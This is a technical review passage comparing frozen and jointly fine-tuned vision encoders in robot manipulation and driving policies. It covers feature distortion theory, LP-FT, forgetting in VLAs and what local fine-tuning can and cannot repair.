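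Training the encoder too little can also hurt performance, even in a model already trained on robot data. Xu, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *The Gaussian Is Enough*, fine-tuned a large policy, LBM 1.0, on eight simulated tasks absent from its pre-training. When they cut the encoder's learning rate, which controls the size of its weight updates, to a tenth of the policy head's, success fell from 56–59% to 41–43% across three versions of the policy. On a real two-armed robot, success fell from 37% to 28% across five tasks, with 250 trials per setting.

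This experiment slowed the encoder's learning without freezing it and kept the number of training steps the same. It therefore measures the harm from undertraining the encoder, which more steps might have reduced. The tests used the tasks in the tuning data, so they show how much encoder training helps in familiar conditions. Xu and colleagues also found that encoders with very different features could give similar success rates. Their results don't show whether such encoders would be equally robust to distribution shift.

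### Where freezing did better

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, froze different parts of a VLA called MiniVLA-OFT. Its two vision encoders are DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and SigLIP, which learned to match images with captions. The researchers trained the VLA on BridgeData V2 and tested it on the same four SimplerEnv tasks as Zhang and colleagues. They call these tests in-distribution, although the training images were real and the test images were rendered. Their out-of-distribution tests added new surroundings, new objects of familiar kinds and new kinds of object.

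| Frozen parts | In-distribution success | Out-of-distribution success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 8.9% |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP | 20.0% | 15.0% |
| DINOv2 only | 30.5% | 33.6% |
| SigLIP only | 31.0% | 29.7% |
| All language layers | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Freezing either vision encoder more than doubled success in-distribution and more than tripled it out-of-distribution. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that training had damaged useful pre-trained features, especially DINOv2's geometric features. But preserving features doesn't fully explain the results, because freezing both encoders worked much worse than freezing one. Freezing only one may have worked best because it kept its general features while the other adapted to the robot, though the experiment doesn't test this directly.

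The averages also depend heavily on a single task, putting an eggplant in a basket. Freezing both encoders raised success on that task from 2% to 34%, which accounts for the entire in-distribution gain. Freezing only SigLIP raised it to 90%, but success with the spoon fell from 22% to 12% and with the carrot from 30% to 10%. Freezing only DINOv2 improved success more evenly across tasks. Its largest out-of-distribution gain was on new objects of familiar kinds, where success rose from 2.0% to 51.3%. On new kinds of object, success hardly changed (12.0% and 11.3%).

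The same researchers repeated the ablation on LIBERO with another policy, VLA-Adapter. They trained it on 90 tasks and tested it on those and on four other suites. Freezing both vision encoders raised in-distribution success from 83% to 92%. On the other suites, the fully trained policy succeeded in 2.5% of trials and the one with frozen vision in 2.3%. No combination of frozen parts exceeded 4.5%, so these results are too close to zero to show which choice copes better with shift.

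The driving result comes from *FROST-Drive* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Its policy receives images from five cameras, the car's recent motion and a command such as "go left", and plans the car's path for the next five seconds. The researchers trained and tested the policy on scenes from the same Waymo dataset, so the test was in-distribution, even though the dataset is rich in rare events such as a fallen pedestrian or an obstacle on a freeway. The test was also open-loop.

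The main score gives a planned position 10 points if it lies within a set tolerance of the recorded path. Outside that tolerance, the score is

$$10 \times 0.1^{\Delta - 1},$$

where $\Delta$ is the error divided by the tolerance, taken in whichever direction is worse. A position at twice the tolerance gets only 1 point. With a frozen encoder from a 14-billion-parameter vision-language model, the policy averaged 8.17, and with the same encoder trained it averaged 8.13. Each score has a stated uncertainty of about 0.015, so the difference is small even by the paper's own estimate. The average distance from the reference path over five seconds showed a clearer advantage for freezing, 1.88 metres against 2.19.

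The result reversed for an encoder of the same size (300 million parameters) that was pre-trained only on labelled photographs. Its score rose from 7.39 when frozen to 7.79 when trained, and the average distance fell from 3.08 to 2.15 metres. Dong and colleagues conclude that training can degrade the broad knowledge in a strong encoder. Their data fit that explanation, but none of their tests separates lost knowledge from other problems in training.

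### Why the results disagree

Distribution shift alone doesn't determine whether joint training or freezing works better. In CALVIN's unseen environment, freezing the encoder hurt every model that Zhang and colleagues tested. In familiar LIBERO tasks, freezing lowered the compact policy's score by 20 points but raised VLA-Adapter's by 9. The Waymo result doesn't resolve the question either, because it comes from an open-loop test. Freezing had its clearer advantage there on distance from a recorded route, but Wang and colleagues found no significant relation between that measure and closed-loop driving quality in their comparison.

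However, success can differ under one shift even when the average stays the same. In *RAFT* (2026), freezing the vision encoder left average success unchanged at 79.62%, but with an unfamiliar object, the frozen version succeeded in 40.57% of trials and the tuned version in 35.85%, a difference of only five trials in 106.

The strength of the jointly trained policy better explains the two SimplerEnv results. With vision frozen, the policies built by Zhang and colleagues scored between 13% and 28%, and MiniVLA-OFT scored 20%, which is within that range. With joint training, Zhang and colleagues' policies scored 47–56%, while MiniVLA-OFT scored 13.5%. Freezing may have looked good for MiniVLA-OFT mainly because its jointly trained version did so poorly.

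MiniVLA-VQ, which shares MiniVLA-OFT's pre-trained model but represents actions differently, supports this reading. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the fully trained MiniVLA-VQ reached 44.0% success in-distribution, well above the best frozen version of MiniVLA-OFT, and 32.9% out-of-distribution, almost equal to it. Their method, which keeps the weights close to their pre-trained values, raised the weak policy's out-of-distribution success by 26.9 points but the stronger policy's by only 1.5. The explanation is still a hypothesis, because the two research groups used different models and Huang and colleagues describe their training data as limited to the tested tasks. Freezing MiniVLA-VQ's encoders and checking whether the benefit disappears would test it directly.

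A jointly trained policy may perform poorly because the encoder's learning rate is too high. Large early updates from an untrained policy head can distort useful features. In the Kepler experiments, a high learning rate collapsed the encoder's features into far fewer independent dimensions, while a rate ten times lower kept most of them. Similarly, in *Latent RL Priors for Data-Efficient Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), small encoder updates improved a policy's success and larger ones reduced it. Together with the results from Xu and colleagues, this suggests that the encoder can learn too slowly as well as too fast. An experiment that compares a frozen encoder with one trained at a single learning rate may therefore reach a conclusion that another rate would reverse. It is unknown whether this happened in the MiniVLA-OFT ablation.

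The amount of tuning data affects how much damage large updates do. In the dexterous-manipulation experiments, they did the most damage with 500 demonstrations, where results also varied more between training runs. The policy was less sensitive with 1,000 or 2,000. But a small dataset is not enough reason to freeze the encoder. Xu and colleagues had only about 200 to 400 demonstrations for each simulated task, and their policy still did better when its encoder learned at the full rate. Earlier training on robot data may have made that safer. No one has shown that the amount of data explains why the SimplerEnv results conflict.

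Encoder quality mattered in the driving experiment, where the weaker encoder needed training and the stronger one did not. The number of features mattered too. When Dong and colleagues cut a larger frozen encoder's output from 5,120 numbers to 256 for each part of an image, the score fell from 8.17 to 7.68. But quality alone can't explain the manipulation results. DINOv2, DINOv3 and the encoders in the Qwen models are all strong by ordinary standards, yet freezing them lowered robot policies' scores by 20 points or more. Size doesn't predict the outcome either. The Qwen2.5VL encoders, with about 700 million parameters, did far worse frozen than trained, while an encoder less than half that size did slightly better frozen in Dong and colleagues' work.

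Whether agents perform better when the model is trained with the policy can also depend on the policy head. In *The Imitator Game* (2026), robots received their task as a video, processed by a frozen encoder. A poorer encoder lowered success by 9 percentage points with the ACT policy head and by 53 points with Diffusion Policy. After ten demonstrations of the new task, the gap between encoders almost closed for ACT but not for Diffusion Policy. This evidence is indirect because the encoder was used to describe the task, not to guide the arm through the scene. Still, it suggests that a strong policy head can compensate for some weaknesses in frozen features, and that results with one head may not carry over to another.

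The precision each task needs may also help explain why freezing worked better for driving than for most robot arms. At ordinary driving speeds, a planned position can be up to 1.8 metres off to the side after five seconds without losing a point on the Waymo score. A gripper that is off by a centimetre or two can miss a mug. Features that locate the road and other cars well enough to plan a path could be much too coarse for a grasp. This is only a hypothesis, because the driving and manipulation experiments differ in many other ways. Researchers could test it by comparing frozen and trained versions of the same encoder on a task that has both a coarse and a precise version.

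## Why can joint fine-tuning weaken an agent in conditions it was not tuned on?

Joint fine-tuning changes the encoder only where that reduces errors on the tuning data. The policy head adapts to the changed features and can then produce wrong actions from features that the tuning data never involved. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) calls this feature distortion and proves that it happens in a simple network. Its experiments used image classifiers, but researchers have since found similar performance drops in simulated robots and cars.

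### A worked example

Suppose a mug stands a distance $x_1$ to the side of the gripper and $x_2$ above it, and the policy only has to output the total distance to travel, $x_1 + x_2$. It computes

$$v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2),$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the encoder's weights and $v$ is the policy head's only weight. Pre-training has produced good features, $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so a head with $v = 1$ would always be right. The builder starts a new head at $v = 0$ and records demonstrations in a kitchen where every mug is level with the gripper. The tuning data contain only $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and the loss is $(vb_1 - 1)^2$.

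With the encoder frozen, training raises $v$ to 1. The answer is then also right for a mug on a higher shelf, even though no demonstration included one.

In joint fine-tuning, $b_1$ and $v$ both change. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, they change at the rates

$$\frac{db_1}{dt} = 2(1 - vb_1)\,v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = 2(1 - vb_1)\,b_1.$$

Multiplying the first rate by $b_1$ and the second by $v$ gives the same result, so $b_1^2 - v^2$ keeps its starting value of 1. Training ends when $vb_1 = 1$. Both conditions hold only at $b_1 \approx 1.272$ and $v \approx 0.786$. Because $x_2$ is always 0 in the tuning data, $b_2$ has no effect on the loss and stays at 1.

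The tuned policy is exactly right for $x_1 = 1$, but for $x_2 = 1$ it outputs 0.786. If a mug stands 10 cm higher, the gripper rises only 7.9 cm. Stopping the training early would make this worse, because the output for $x_2 = 1$ always equals $v$, which rises from 0 and never exceeds 0.786. The distortion causes this error when the demonstrations don't vary the mug's height. Adding demonstrations that do would solve the problem, since $b_2$ would then adjust along with $b_1$.

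### The general result

Kumar and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with many inputs. An encoder matrix $B$ turns an input $x$ into $k$ features, and a head $v$ combines them into one output. The right answer is $v_\star^\top B_\star x$ for some ideal encoder and head, and this rule stays the same under the shift. The proof assumes that the tuning data leave some directions of the input space uncovered, like $x_2$ in the example, and that the shifted data include them. The pre-trained encoder lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of the ideal one, and the head starts at zero or at random values. At every point in joint fine-tuning, the average squared error under the shift, $L_{\text{ood}}$, then satisfies

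$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \epsilon\right).$$

The factor $\sigma_{\min}$ is larger when the shifted inputs vary strongly in every direction. The term $\cos\theta$ is the smallest overlap between the directions the encoder uses and those missing from the tuning data. The alignment error $\varphi$ measures how far the starting head is from the ideal one, and $w_\star$ combines the ideal encoder and head into one set of weights.

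The proof follows the same logic as the example. The policy would be right about inputs that the tuning data left out only if its head came close to the ideal head. But the head and the encoder change together, so by the time the head got that close, the features of the tuned inputs would have changed so much that the policy would be wrong about those inputs. Kumar and colleagues also proved that as the pre-trained features approach the ideal ones, the error of a policy with a frozen encoder becomes negligible compared with that of a jointly tuned one.

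They tested these predictions on ten shifts between image datasets, with encoders such as CLIP. For one shift, they tuned the model on sketches and tested it on photographs, clip art and paintings. The table shows average accuracy.

| Training method | Familiar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Head only, encoder frozen | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Joint fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head first, then both | 85.7% | 68.9% |

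Joint fine-tuning did worse than training only the head on eight of the ten shifts. On the other two, the test images closely resembled the tuning data. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the losses, because the tuning sets ranged from about 20,000 images to more than a million. As in the example, stopping early didn't solve the problem. Even when the researchers used the shifted test images to choose the best stopping point and learning rate, joint fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, while training only the head averaged 67.1%.

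The measured distortion was much less clear-cut than in the example. On an animal-classification task, joint fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The unfamiliar features moved less, as predicted, but still almost 90% as far, whereas $b_2$ in the example did not move at all. This is unsurprising because a deep network uses the same weights for both kinds of image. Distortion probably explains part of the lost accuracy, but these distances don't show how much.

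### If the pre-trained features are poor

The theorem gives no reason to avoid tuning poor features. The formula subtracts $\epsilon$ from the rest of the bracket, so the bracket becomes negative if the features are bad enough. The theorem then guarantees only that the error is above a negative number, which is true of any error.

Joint fine-tuning can be the more robust choice in this case. Suppose pre-training left $b_1$ at 0.5 and $b_2$ at 1. With the encoder frozen, the head fits the tuning data at $v = 2$, so its answer for $x_2 = 1$ is 2, twice the right distance. Joint fine-tuning again keeps $b_1^2 - v^2$ at its starting value, which is now 0.25. Training ends at $b_1 \approx 1.064$ and $v \approx 0.940$, so the answer is 0.94. The frozen encoder gives a worse answer because the head has to compensate for the error in $b_1$, which makes the answer wrong whenever $x_2$ is not 0.

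Kumar and colleagues saw the same reversal in practice. With a good encoder on the animal task, training only the head reached 82.2% accuracy on unfamiliar breeds and species, while joint fine-tuning reached 77.8%. With an older, weaker encoder, joint fine-tuning did better, reaching 71% compared with 66% for training only the head.

This may explain why joint training helped robot policies even in CALVIN's unseen environment. Whether features are good enough to protect depends on the task, and the frozen encoders that Zhang and colleagues tested seemed to lack information needed for control, however well they handled photographs.

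### Training the head first

The distortion in the example arises because the head starts far from its ideal value. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT), which first trains the head on a frozen encoder, then unfreezes the encoder and trains both. In the example, the first stage ends at $v = 1$ with no error left, so the second stage changes nothing and the answer for $x_2 = 1$ stays correct.

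In the image experiments, LP-FT moved the features about a twentieth as far as ordinary joint fine-tuning on the animal task, and it matched or beat joint fine-tuning on all ten shifts. However, the proof that it prevents distortion applies only when the features are perfect, in which case a frozen encoder would be enough. LP-FT can fail when the features are poor. For example, if $b_1$ starts at 0.5, the first stage ends at $v = 2$ with no error on the tuning data, so the second stage has nothing to correct and the policy still outputs 2.

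The original theory also covers only linear networks. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) extended the explanation to Transformers, the architecture behind most language models and VLAs, by approximating the network's output as responding linearly to small changes in its weights. Under this approximation, the change in the features depends on the head's remaining error, which the first stage reduces.

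They also found that the first stage makes the head's weights larger, so a small change in the features produces a large change in the output. The encoder then has to change less to produce the same improvement. As a side effect, the model's predicted probabilities become less reliable, but a simple rescaling can correct them.

Later image experiments make LP-FT look less dependable. *Lipsum-FT* (2024) compares it with training only the head on CLIP models of three sizes. Under distribution shift, LP-FT averaged 44.9%, 53.3% and 64.5%, while training only the head averaged 45.0%, 54.4% and 67.4%. The second stage of LP-FT did not improve robustness at any size, and it lowered the largest model's average by almost three points.

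The effect of joint fine-tuning also depends on the pre-trained model. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, tuned models on each of eight shifted image datasets and tested them on the other seven. For a model pre-trained on about a million labelled photographs, joint fine-tuning raised average accuracy on the other datasets by 1.3 points and LP-FT raised it by 2.3. CLIP models pre-trained on far larger collections were more robust at first, but tuning on small datasets left them less robust than models with less pre-training. For the CLIP model with the most pre-training data, about two billion captioned images, training only the head worked best.

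The most robust model before tuning may therefore not be the most robust one afterwards. Hwang and colleagues did not see this collapse in the models trained on labelled photographs, so it may depend on the kind of pre-training as well as the amount. These experiments all concern classification, where the head is usually a single layer. A robot's policy head is often a deeper network that outputs continuous movements, and success also depends on how the policy's errors compound.

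### Frozen features in model-based agents

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to predict the results of its actions and uses the predictions to choose or practise actions. DreamerV3, a widely used algorithm of this kind, trains a world model to predict the agent's next internal state and reward, then trains the policy on sequences that the world model generates. The encoder has to support both good predictions and good actions.

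In *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024) found that frozen encoders did not help model-based agents. They put frozen models, including CLIP and DINOv2, into two algorithms, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, with a trainable linear layer after each encoder. The ten simulated tasks included moving simple bodies, handling objects with a robot arm and collecting objects in a set of rooms. The agents trained on 80% of the possible variations, such as colours, sizes and object positions, and the researchers tested them on the remaining 20%.

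Agents that learned their encoder from scratch generally did better than agents with frozen pre-trained encoders, on both familiar and new variations. Even frozen encoders that the researchers had pre-trained on images from the tasks themselves did worse. The frozen encoders did not speed up learning either.

Schneider and colleagues looked for the cause in the world models of agents trained to swing up a pendulum. Agents that predicted rewards badly also tended to perform badly, with a correlation of $-0.66$ between reward error and performance. Errors in predicting the next state correlated only weakly with performance ($-0.22$), and this correlation could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the frozen features lacked reward information or made it hard to extract. This is plausible because ordinary pre-training doesn't teach an encoder to separate good pendulum states from bad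 ones.

The agents differed in what they had to reconstruct as well as in how they obtained their features, which complicates the comparison. DreamerV3 normally learns partly by reconstructing the camera image from its internal state, but the versions with a frozen encoder reconstructed the encoder's features instead.

### Frozen, partly tuned and fully tuned encoders

Jones and colleagues suspected that the shifts in that study were too mild, because the agents had already trained on other variations of the same kind. They repeated the comparison with DreamerV3 and added "hard shifts", which change something that stayed constant throughout training. They also tested whether tuning the encoder would remove the disadvantage of fixed features.

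They replaced DreamerV3's image encoder with small versions of DINOv2 and CLIP. Each was either frozen, trainable in the last quarter of its layers, or fully trainable. The trainable layers learned at a tenth of the rate used for the rest of the agent. A baseline agent learned its encoder from scratch. The researchers trained every version with three random seeds on two simulated tasks:

| Task | Training conditions | Milder shift | Hardest shift |
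|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object and bring it to a goal | Light wooden table | New objects and positions | The same, on a darker table |
| Drive on a busy four-lane highway | Bright and mostly sunny | Cloud, fog and rain | Night with fog, in some tests with heavy rain |

They scored each agent by its normalised return,

$$G_{\text{norm}} = \frac{G_a - G_r}{G_m - G_r},$$

where $G_a$ is the agent's average total reward, $G_r$ that of an agent acting at random, and $G_m$ the theoretical maximum. A score of 0 is no better than acting at random, so a drop of more than 100% means that the agent has become worse than random.

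On the familiar table, the baseline scored highest, followed by the two fully tuned agents. Results improved with more tuning of the encoder. New objects and positions lowered returns by only 4.7% on average, and the baseline still beat the agents with pre-trained encoders. This agrees with the earlier negative finding and suggests that it holds for mild shifts.

On the darker table, the ranking of the agents reversed. The baseline's return fell by 106%, and the fully tuned agents also did worse than random. They tended to turn the wrist camera away from the table. The agents with frozen or partly tuned encoders still achieved high returns, and the partly tuned DINOv2 agent had the smallest drop, 28%.

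In the driving task, both the partly and the fully tuned DINOv2 agents did better than the baseline in sunny weather. The baseline lost 79% of its return under the milder shift and 87% under the hardest. The fully tuned agents coped fairly well with the milder shift but collapsed under the hardest one. The frozen DINOv2 agent lost the smallest share of its sunny-weather return, 6% under the milder shift and 33% under the hardest.

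Frozen CLIP already drove much worse than the others in sunny weather. Jones and colleagues attribute this to a lack of spatial detail. The CLIP agent received one summary vector for the whole image, while the DINOv2 agent received features for each patch, so the poor driving may be due as much to how they connected the encoder as to CLIP itself. A small percentage drop is also of little use to a builder if the agent starts from a low score.

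Feature distortion could explain the results, but so could the encoder learning to depend on irrelevant details during tuning, much as a head on a frozen encoder can learn to depend on brightness. Attention maps show the fully tuned CLIP agent attending more to the table and less to the object. Jones and colleagues suggest that the encoder had learned to use details of the light wood that happened to help during training. Training the head first, which they did not test, would not necessarily prevent this.

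### What the tuned encoders had forgotten

Jones and colleagues measured how much of their pre-training the encoders had lost by taking them out of the agents and testing them on ordinary photographs. They classified each photograph using the five labelled photographs with the most similar features. This k-nearest-neighbour test needs no new training, so it measures how well the features still separate kinds of object. Accuracy fell with partial tuning and was very poor after full tuning. They also used the Jaccard index to measure how well the encoder's attention still picked out objects. They then compared each measure with the agents' returns under the hardest shift.

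| Measure | Correlation in driving | Correlation on the table-top |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on photographs | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Jaccard index | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Return in familiar conditions | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Success in familiar conditions therefore did not predict robustness, while the measures of forgetting predicted it well. Burns and colleagues had found that accuracy on photographs predicted little, but they compared different frozen encoders. In this experiment, several agents started with the same encoder, so lower accuracy mostly reflects what the encoder lost during tuning.

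Agents that forgot less were not always more robust. Partial tuning reduced both measures, yet the partly tuned agent beat the frozen one under the hardest shift in every comparison but one of the four, DINOv2 in driving. Some loss of general ability may be worth accepting if the tuned layers make the agent better at its task.

These correlations come from only a few versions of the agent, and two simulated tasks with three seeds each can't establish a general rule. Jones and colleagues also used only small encoders and a single learning rate for tuning them.

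### How much does robot training damage a VLA?

Estimates of forgetting in VLAs depend heavily on the measure. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports one of the largest declines. After training on robot data, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL fell from 88.87% to 0.04% on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in an image. Mixing in an equal proportion of general image questions did not prevent the decline. Guessing would score about 50%, so a score near zero suggests that the model no longer gave usable answers, though its features might still have distinguished the objects.

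In *AEGIS* (2026), 1,500 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on robot data raised a model's loss on held-out questions about images by 98%, but its accuracy on a separate set of questions fell by only 2.8 points. Both measure the same damage, but loss also rises as the model becomes less confident in the right answer, which can happen long before its answer changes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights, delayed the rise in loss by about 200 steps but did not stop it.

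In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) used several measures to compare OpenVLA with PrismaticVLM, the vision-language model it is based on. Attention maps showed that general vision-language models focused on the object named in the instruction, while OpenVLA's attention often spread to the background or to other objects. When the researchers plotted the models' internal features for cups, bottles and knives, PrismaticVLM's features formed three separate clusters, while OpenVLA's overlapped. Such plots can help find a problem but give only a rough idea of its size.

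For a more direct test, the researchers built VL-Think, in which a simulated arm must put a carrot on the board that shows a named symbol. The carrot is always easy to grasp, so most failures should come from choosing the wrong board. PrismaticVLM can't move an arm, so it had to say instead whether the symbol was present and where. The last column shows OpenVLA after training with the researchers' protective method.

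| Symbol on the board | PrismaticVLM | OpenVLA | OpenVLA with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 69% | 69% | 82% |
| Shape | 59% | 40% | 48% |
| Public information sign | 62% | 24% | 30% |
| Weather icon | 62% | 32% | 27% |
| Traffic sign | 48% | 29% | 28% |
| Arrow | 47% | 26% | 24% |
| Odd or even number | 45% | 43% | 42% |
| Laundry symbol | 37% | 30% | 29% |

OpenVLA did as well as PrismaticVLM on colours, so the need to move the carrot can't by itself explain the losses elsewhere. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that robot training preserves knowledge of things that appear in robot data. Instructions often mention colours but seldom weather icons. However, the two models were given different forms of the test, and the exact size of each loss is uncertain.

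The protective method adds a second term to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{action}} + \lambda L_{\text{align}}.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the robot's actions. The second is lower when the model's features for each image patch resemble those of a separate, frozen vision model, the teacher. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this resemblance counts, and 0.2 worked best. The model can still change to fit the robot's task, but the second term penalizes it for moving away from the teacher's general features.

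The researchers used LoRA to tune OpenVLA on 1,400 simulated demonstrations, with and without the extra alignment term, and tested both versions under 13 shifts. Averaged within each type of shift, alignment raised success from 53% to 61% for new objects and instructions, from 66% to 72% for visual changes, and from 33% to 39% for changed positions of the arm or objects. It helped under every shift except moving the object during the attempt, where success fell from 23% to 20%.

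The researchers also trained a simple classifier on each model's frozen features to recognise 100 kinds of object. Its accuracy was 79.9% with OpenVLA before this tuning, 77.5% after ordinary tuning and 82.1% after tuning with alignment. Alignment therefore more than reversed the small loss in general visual features. But it recovered little of the forgotten knowledge of symbols, as measured by VL-Think, so the better control under shift probably came from steadier visual features.

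Freezing OpenVLA's vision encoder instead gave success rates of only 1–5% under all 13 shifts. A policy that fails this badly under every shift has probably not learned the task, so the result is weak evidence about how robust frozen features are. It still shows that freezing an encoder and preserving useful features during joint training can have very different effects.

### Which part of the VLA changes?

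Forgetting may be worse elsewhere in the model than in the vision encoder. Kachaev and colleagues reached 61% success on new objects and instructions by aligning the middle layers of the language model, where visual and language information combine, compared with 55% by aligning the vision encoder. But Huang and colleagues cite an earlier project, ReVLA, that found severe damage in OpenVLA's DINOv2 encoder. Depth maps derived from its features had become nearly uniform.

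In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) tracked such changes as a VLA learned new tasks. They trained π0 on the ten tasks of each LIBERO suite one after another, drawing half of each training batch from the new task and half from stored recordings of earlier ones. After each task, they tested the model on every task it had learned so far, both in the standard scenes and under the seven kinds of shift in LIBERO-Plus.

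In the standard scenes, average success on earlier tasks changed by less than four points in every suite and rose in three of the four. Under the shifts, it fell by 40, 48, 42 and 16 points, often to zero after training on just one or two more tasks. The stored recordings had preserved performance only in the conditions they covered, so a builder who repeated just the original tests would have concluded that the updates were safe.

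The vision encoder's features changed little, even though all its weights were trainable. The part that generates actions changed most. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict the gripper and object positions from the model's later features. Probes trained on standard scenes failed badly under the shifts, but probes trained on the shifted scenes recovered much of the accuracy. This means most of the position information was still in the features, but in a form that probes trained on standard scenes could not use.

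This resembles the worked example, where the feature for $x_2$ stayed intact but the head used it incorrectly. It suggests that retraining the later layers on some shifted data might restore much of the lost performance, though Ruiz and colleagues did not try this. They tested one model with one random seed, and their probes show only that the feature changes accompanied the failures.

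## How much can fine-tuning on data from the deployment site repair?

If joint fine-tuning weakens an agent in conditions missing from its tuning data, a builder can try collecting data from those conditions. For the dish-sorting arm, this means recording demonstrations in the second kitchen, so that the shift is no longer unseen. Whether this works depends on what causes the failures, how much data the builder collects, and whether the encoder can change during tuning.

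### What local data cannot repair

In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang and colleagues consider an owner who already has a robot or vehicle, wants to run a public model on it, and has little or no local data. Their procedure, TRIAGE, first rejects any model that needs a view the sensors don't provide or that responds too slowly, however well it scores on benchmarks. The owner uses data for fine-tuning only after this step, because Huang and colleagues prove that tuning data can't close a sensing gap or a latency gap.

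For the sensing gap, suppose a model expects a wide image $S$, but the vehicle's camera supplies only a narrower part of it, $S'$. A policy with the wide image can always crop it and then do whatever the best narrow-image policy would do. The wide image therefore allows results at least as good. If $R^*$ is the lowest expected loss that any policy can reach with a given input, then every policy $\pi'$ that sees only the narrow image satisfies

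$$R(\pi') \ge R^*(S') \ge R^*(S),$$

whether or not anyone has tuned it on local data. The two limits are equal only if some optimal policy can do without the missing part of the view. A policy can often infer distance from a single image, for example, but it can't infer the presence of a car outside the frame. In 222 recorded moments from turns, cutting the image to 60% of its width and height removed the place where the car would be two seconds later in 79.7% of cases.

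The result gives a lower bound on the error, and a public model's error usually starts well above that bound. Fine-tuning on local data can therefore help a vehicle with a narrow camera, but it can't reduce the error below the bound.

Fine-tuning can also compensate for only part of the latency gap. If a controller needs a command every $\delta$ seconds and the model takes $\tau$ seconds to produce one, each command is based on an observation at least $k = \lceil \tau/\delta \rceil$ steps old. Tuning can teach the model to extrapolate steady motion, but not to foresee a pedestrian who steps out during the delay.

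The harm depends on what the controller does while it waits. If it repeats the last command, and that command's acceleration is wrong by $\Delta a$, the position error grows to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta a\,(k\delta)^2.$$

An acceleration error of 2 m/s² held for one second puts a car one metre from its intended position. In simulation, the driving model SimLingo finished every route in one town without a collision when it had unlimited time to plan. It collided on 80% of routes when it had a deadline of half a second and the controller repeated the old command each time it missed it. It had no collisions when the camera image froze for up to three seconds at a time but it still received its current speed and position. This suggests that an old image does less harm than an old command, although the comparison is uneven because the camera froze only occasionally, while SimLingo missed the deadline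 with at least half of its plans.

A controller can tolerate more delay if it follows the last plan from the car's current position instead of repeating a command. Fine-tuning doesn't shorten the delay. It left one model's computing time almost unchanged (+0.18%). Another model became 13.3% slower because its added LoRA matrices remained separate from the original weights.

For the distribution gap, the researchers borrow a bound from the theory of domain adaptation. Suppose training gives weight $\alpha$ to $N$ examples from the new site and $1-\alpha$ to $m$ examples from the old one. With high probability, the resulting policy $\hat\pi$ has a loss at the new site of at most

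$$R_{\text{new}}(\hat\pi) \le R_{\text{new}}(\pi^*) + \epsilon(\alpha, N, m) + 2(1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda\right).$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best available policy for the new site, $d$ measures how much the two sites differ, and $\lambda$ is the combined error of the best single policy for both. The error from learning on a limited sample, $\epsilon$, shrinks as $N$ grows and rises as $\alpha$ puts more weight on the new site. A large $\alpha$ is therefore risky when there are few local examples, but with many, $\alpha$ can approach 1 and the difference between the sites drops out of the bound.

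The bound explains why local data can work, but a builder can't use it to work out how much to collect. It also doesn't account for the pre-trained weights that tuning starts from, and Huang and colleagues use it only as an analogy.

### A frozen encoder can look like a missing sensor

When an error persists after fine-tuning, a builder may conclude that the camera misses something. Huang and colleagues tested this inference on ReCogDrive, a driving VLA. They cropped its camera image, enlarged what remained to the original size, and fine-tuned the model on about 18,000 local samples. They also fine-tuned a version with the full view. On turns only, they measured the distance between the planned position two seconds ahead and the position the human driver reached.

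In the first runs, the adapters in the vision encoder did not train, so the encoder stayed frozen; the researchers later repeated the experiment with a trainable encoder. The table gives the extra error caused by the crop. Its last column divides the extra error left after tuning by the improvement from tuning with the full view. The researchers treated a ratio of 25% or more as the sign of a sensing gap.

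| Width and height kept | Encoder | Extra error before tuning | Extra error after tuning (95% interval) | Share of full-view improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Frozen | 22.1 cm | 5.6 cm (2.0 to 9.6) | 43% |
| 60% | Trained, first seed | 21.8 cm | 2.2 cm (−0.1 to 4.5) | 19% |
| 60% | Trained, second seed | 21.8 cm | 2.6 cm (−0.1 to 5.2) | 21% |
| 45% | Trained | 33.9 cm | 5.5 cm (1.4 to 10.1) | 47% |
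| 30% | Frozen | 37.1 cm | 13.3 cm (7.3 to 20.2) | 102% |
| 30% | Trained | 37.0 cm | 9.0 cm (4.4 to 14.1) | 77% |

The 60% crop passed the test for a sensing gap when the encoder was frozen, which might have led an owner to buy a wider camera, but it no longer passed when the encoder was trained. Both intervals include zero, so the experiment can't show that the crop still reduced performance after tuning. More than half of the apparent sensing gap came from freezing the encoder, possibly because enlarging the crop changes the size and position of everything in the image, and only a trainable encoder can adjust to that.

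The strongest crop left a clear loss in both versions, as the theory predicts when important parts of the scene are missing. But a milder crop, which kept 75% of the width and height, left a loss of 4.1 cm with a trained encoder, more than the 60% crop did. Most rows in the table come from a single training run, and the turns come from only three cities.

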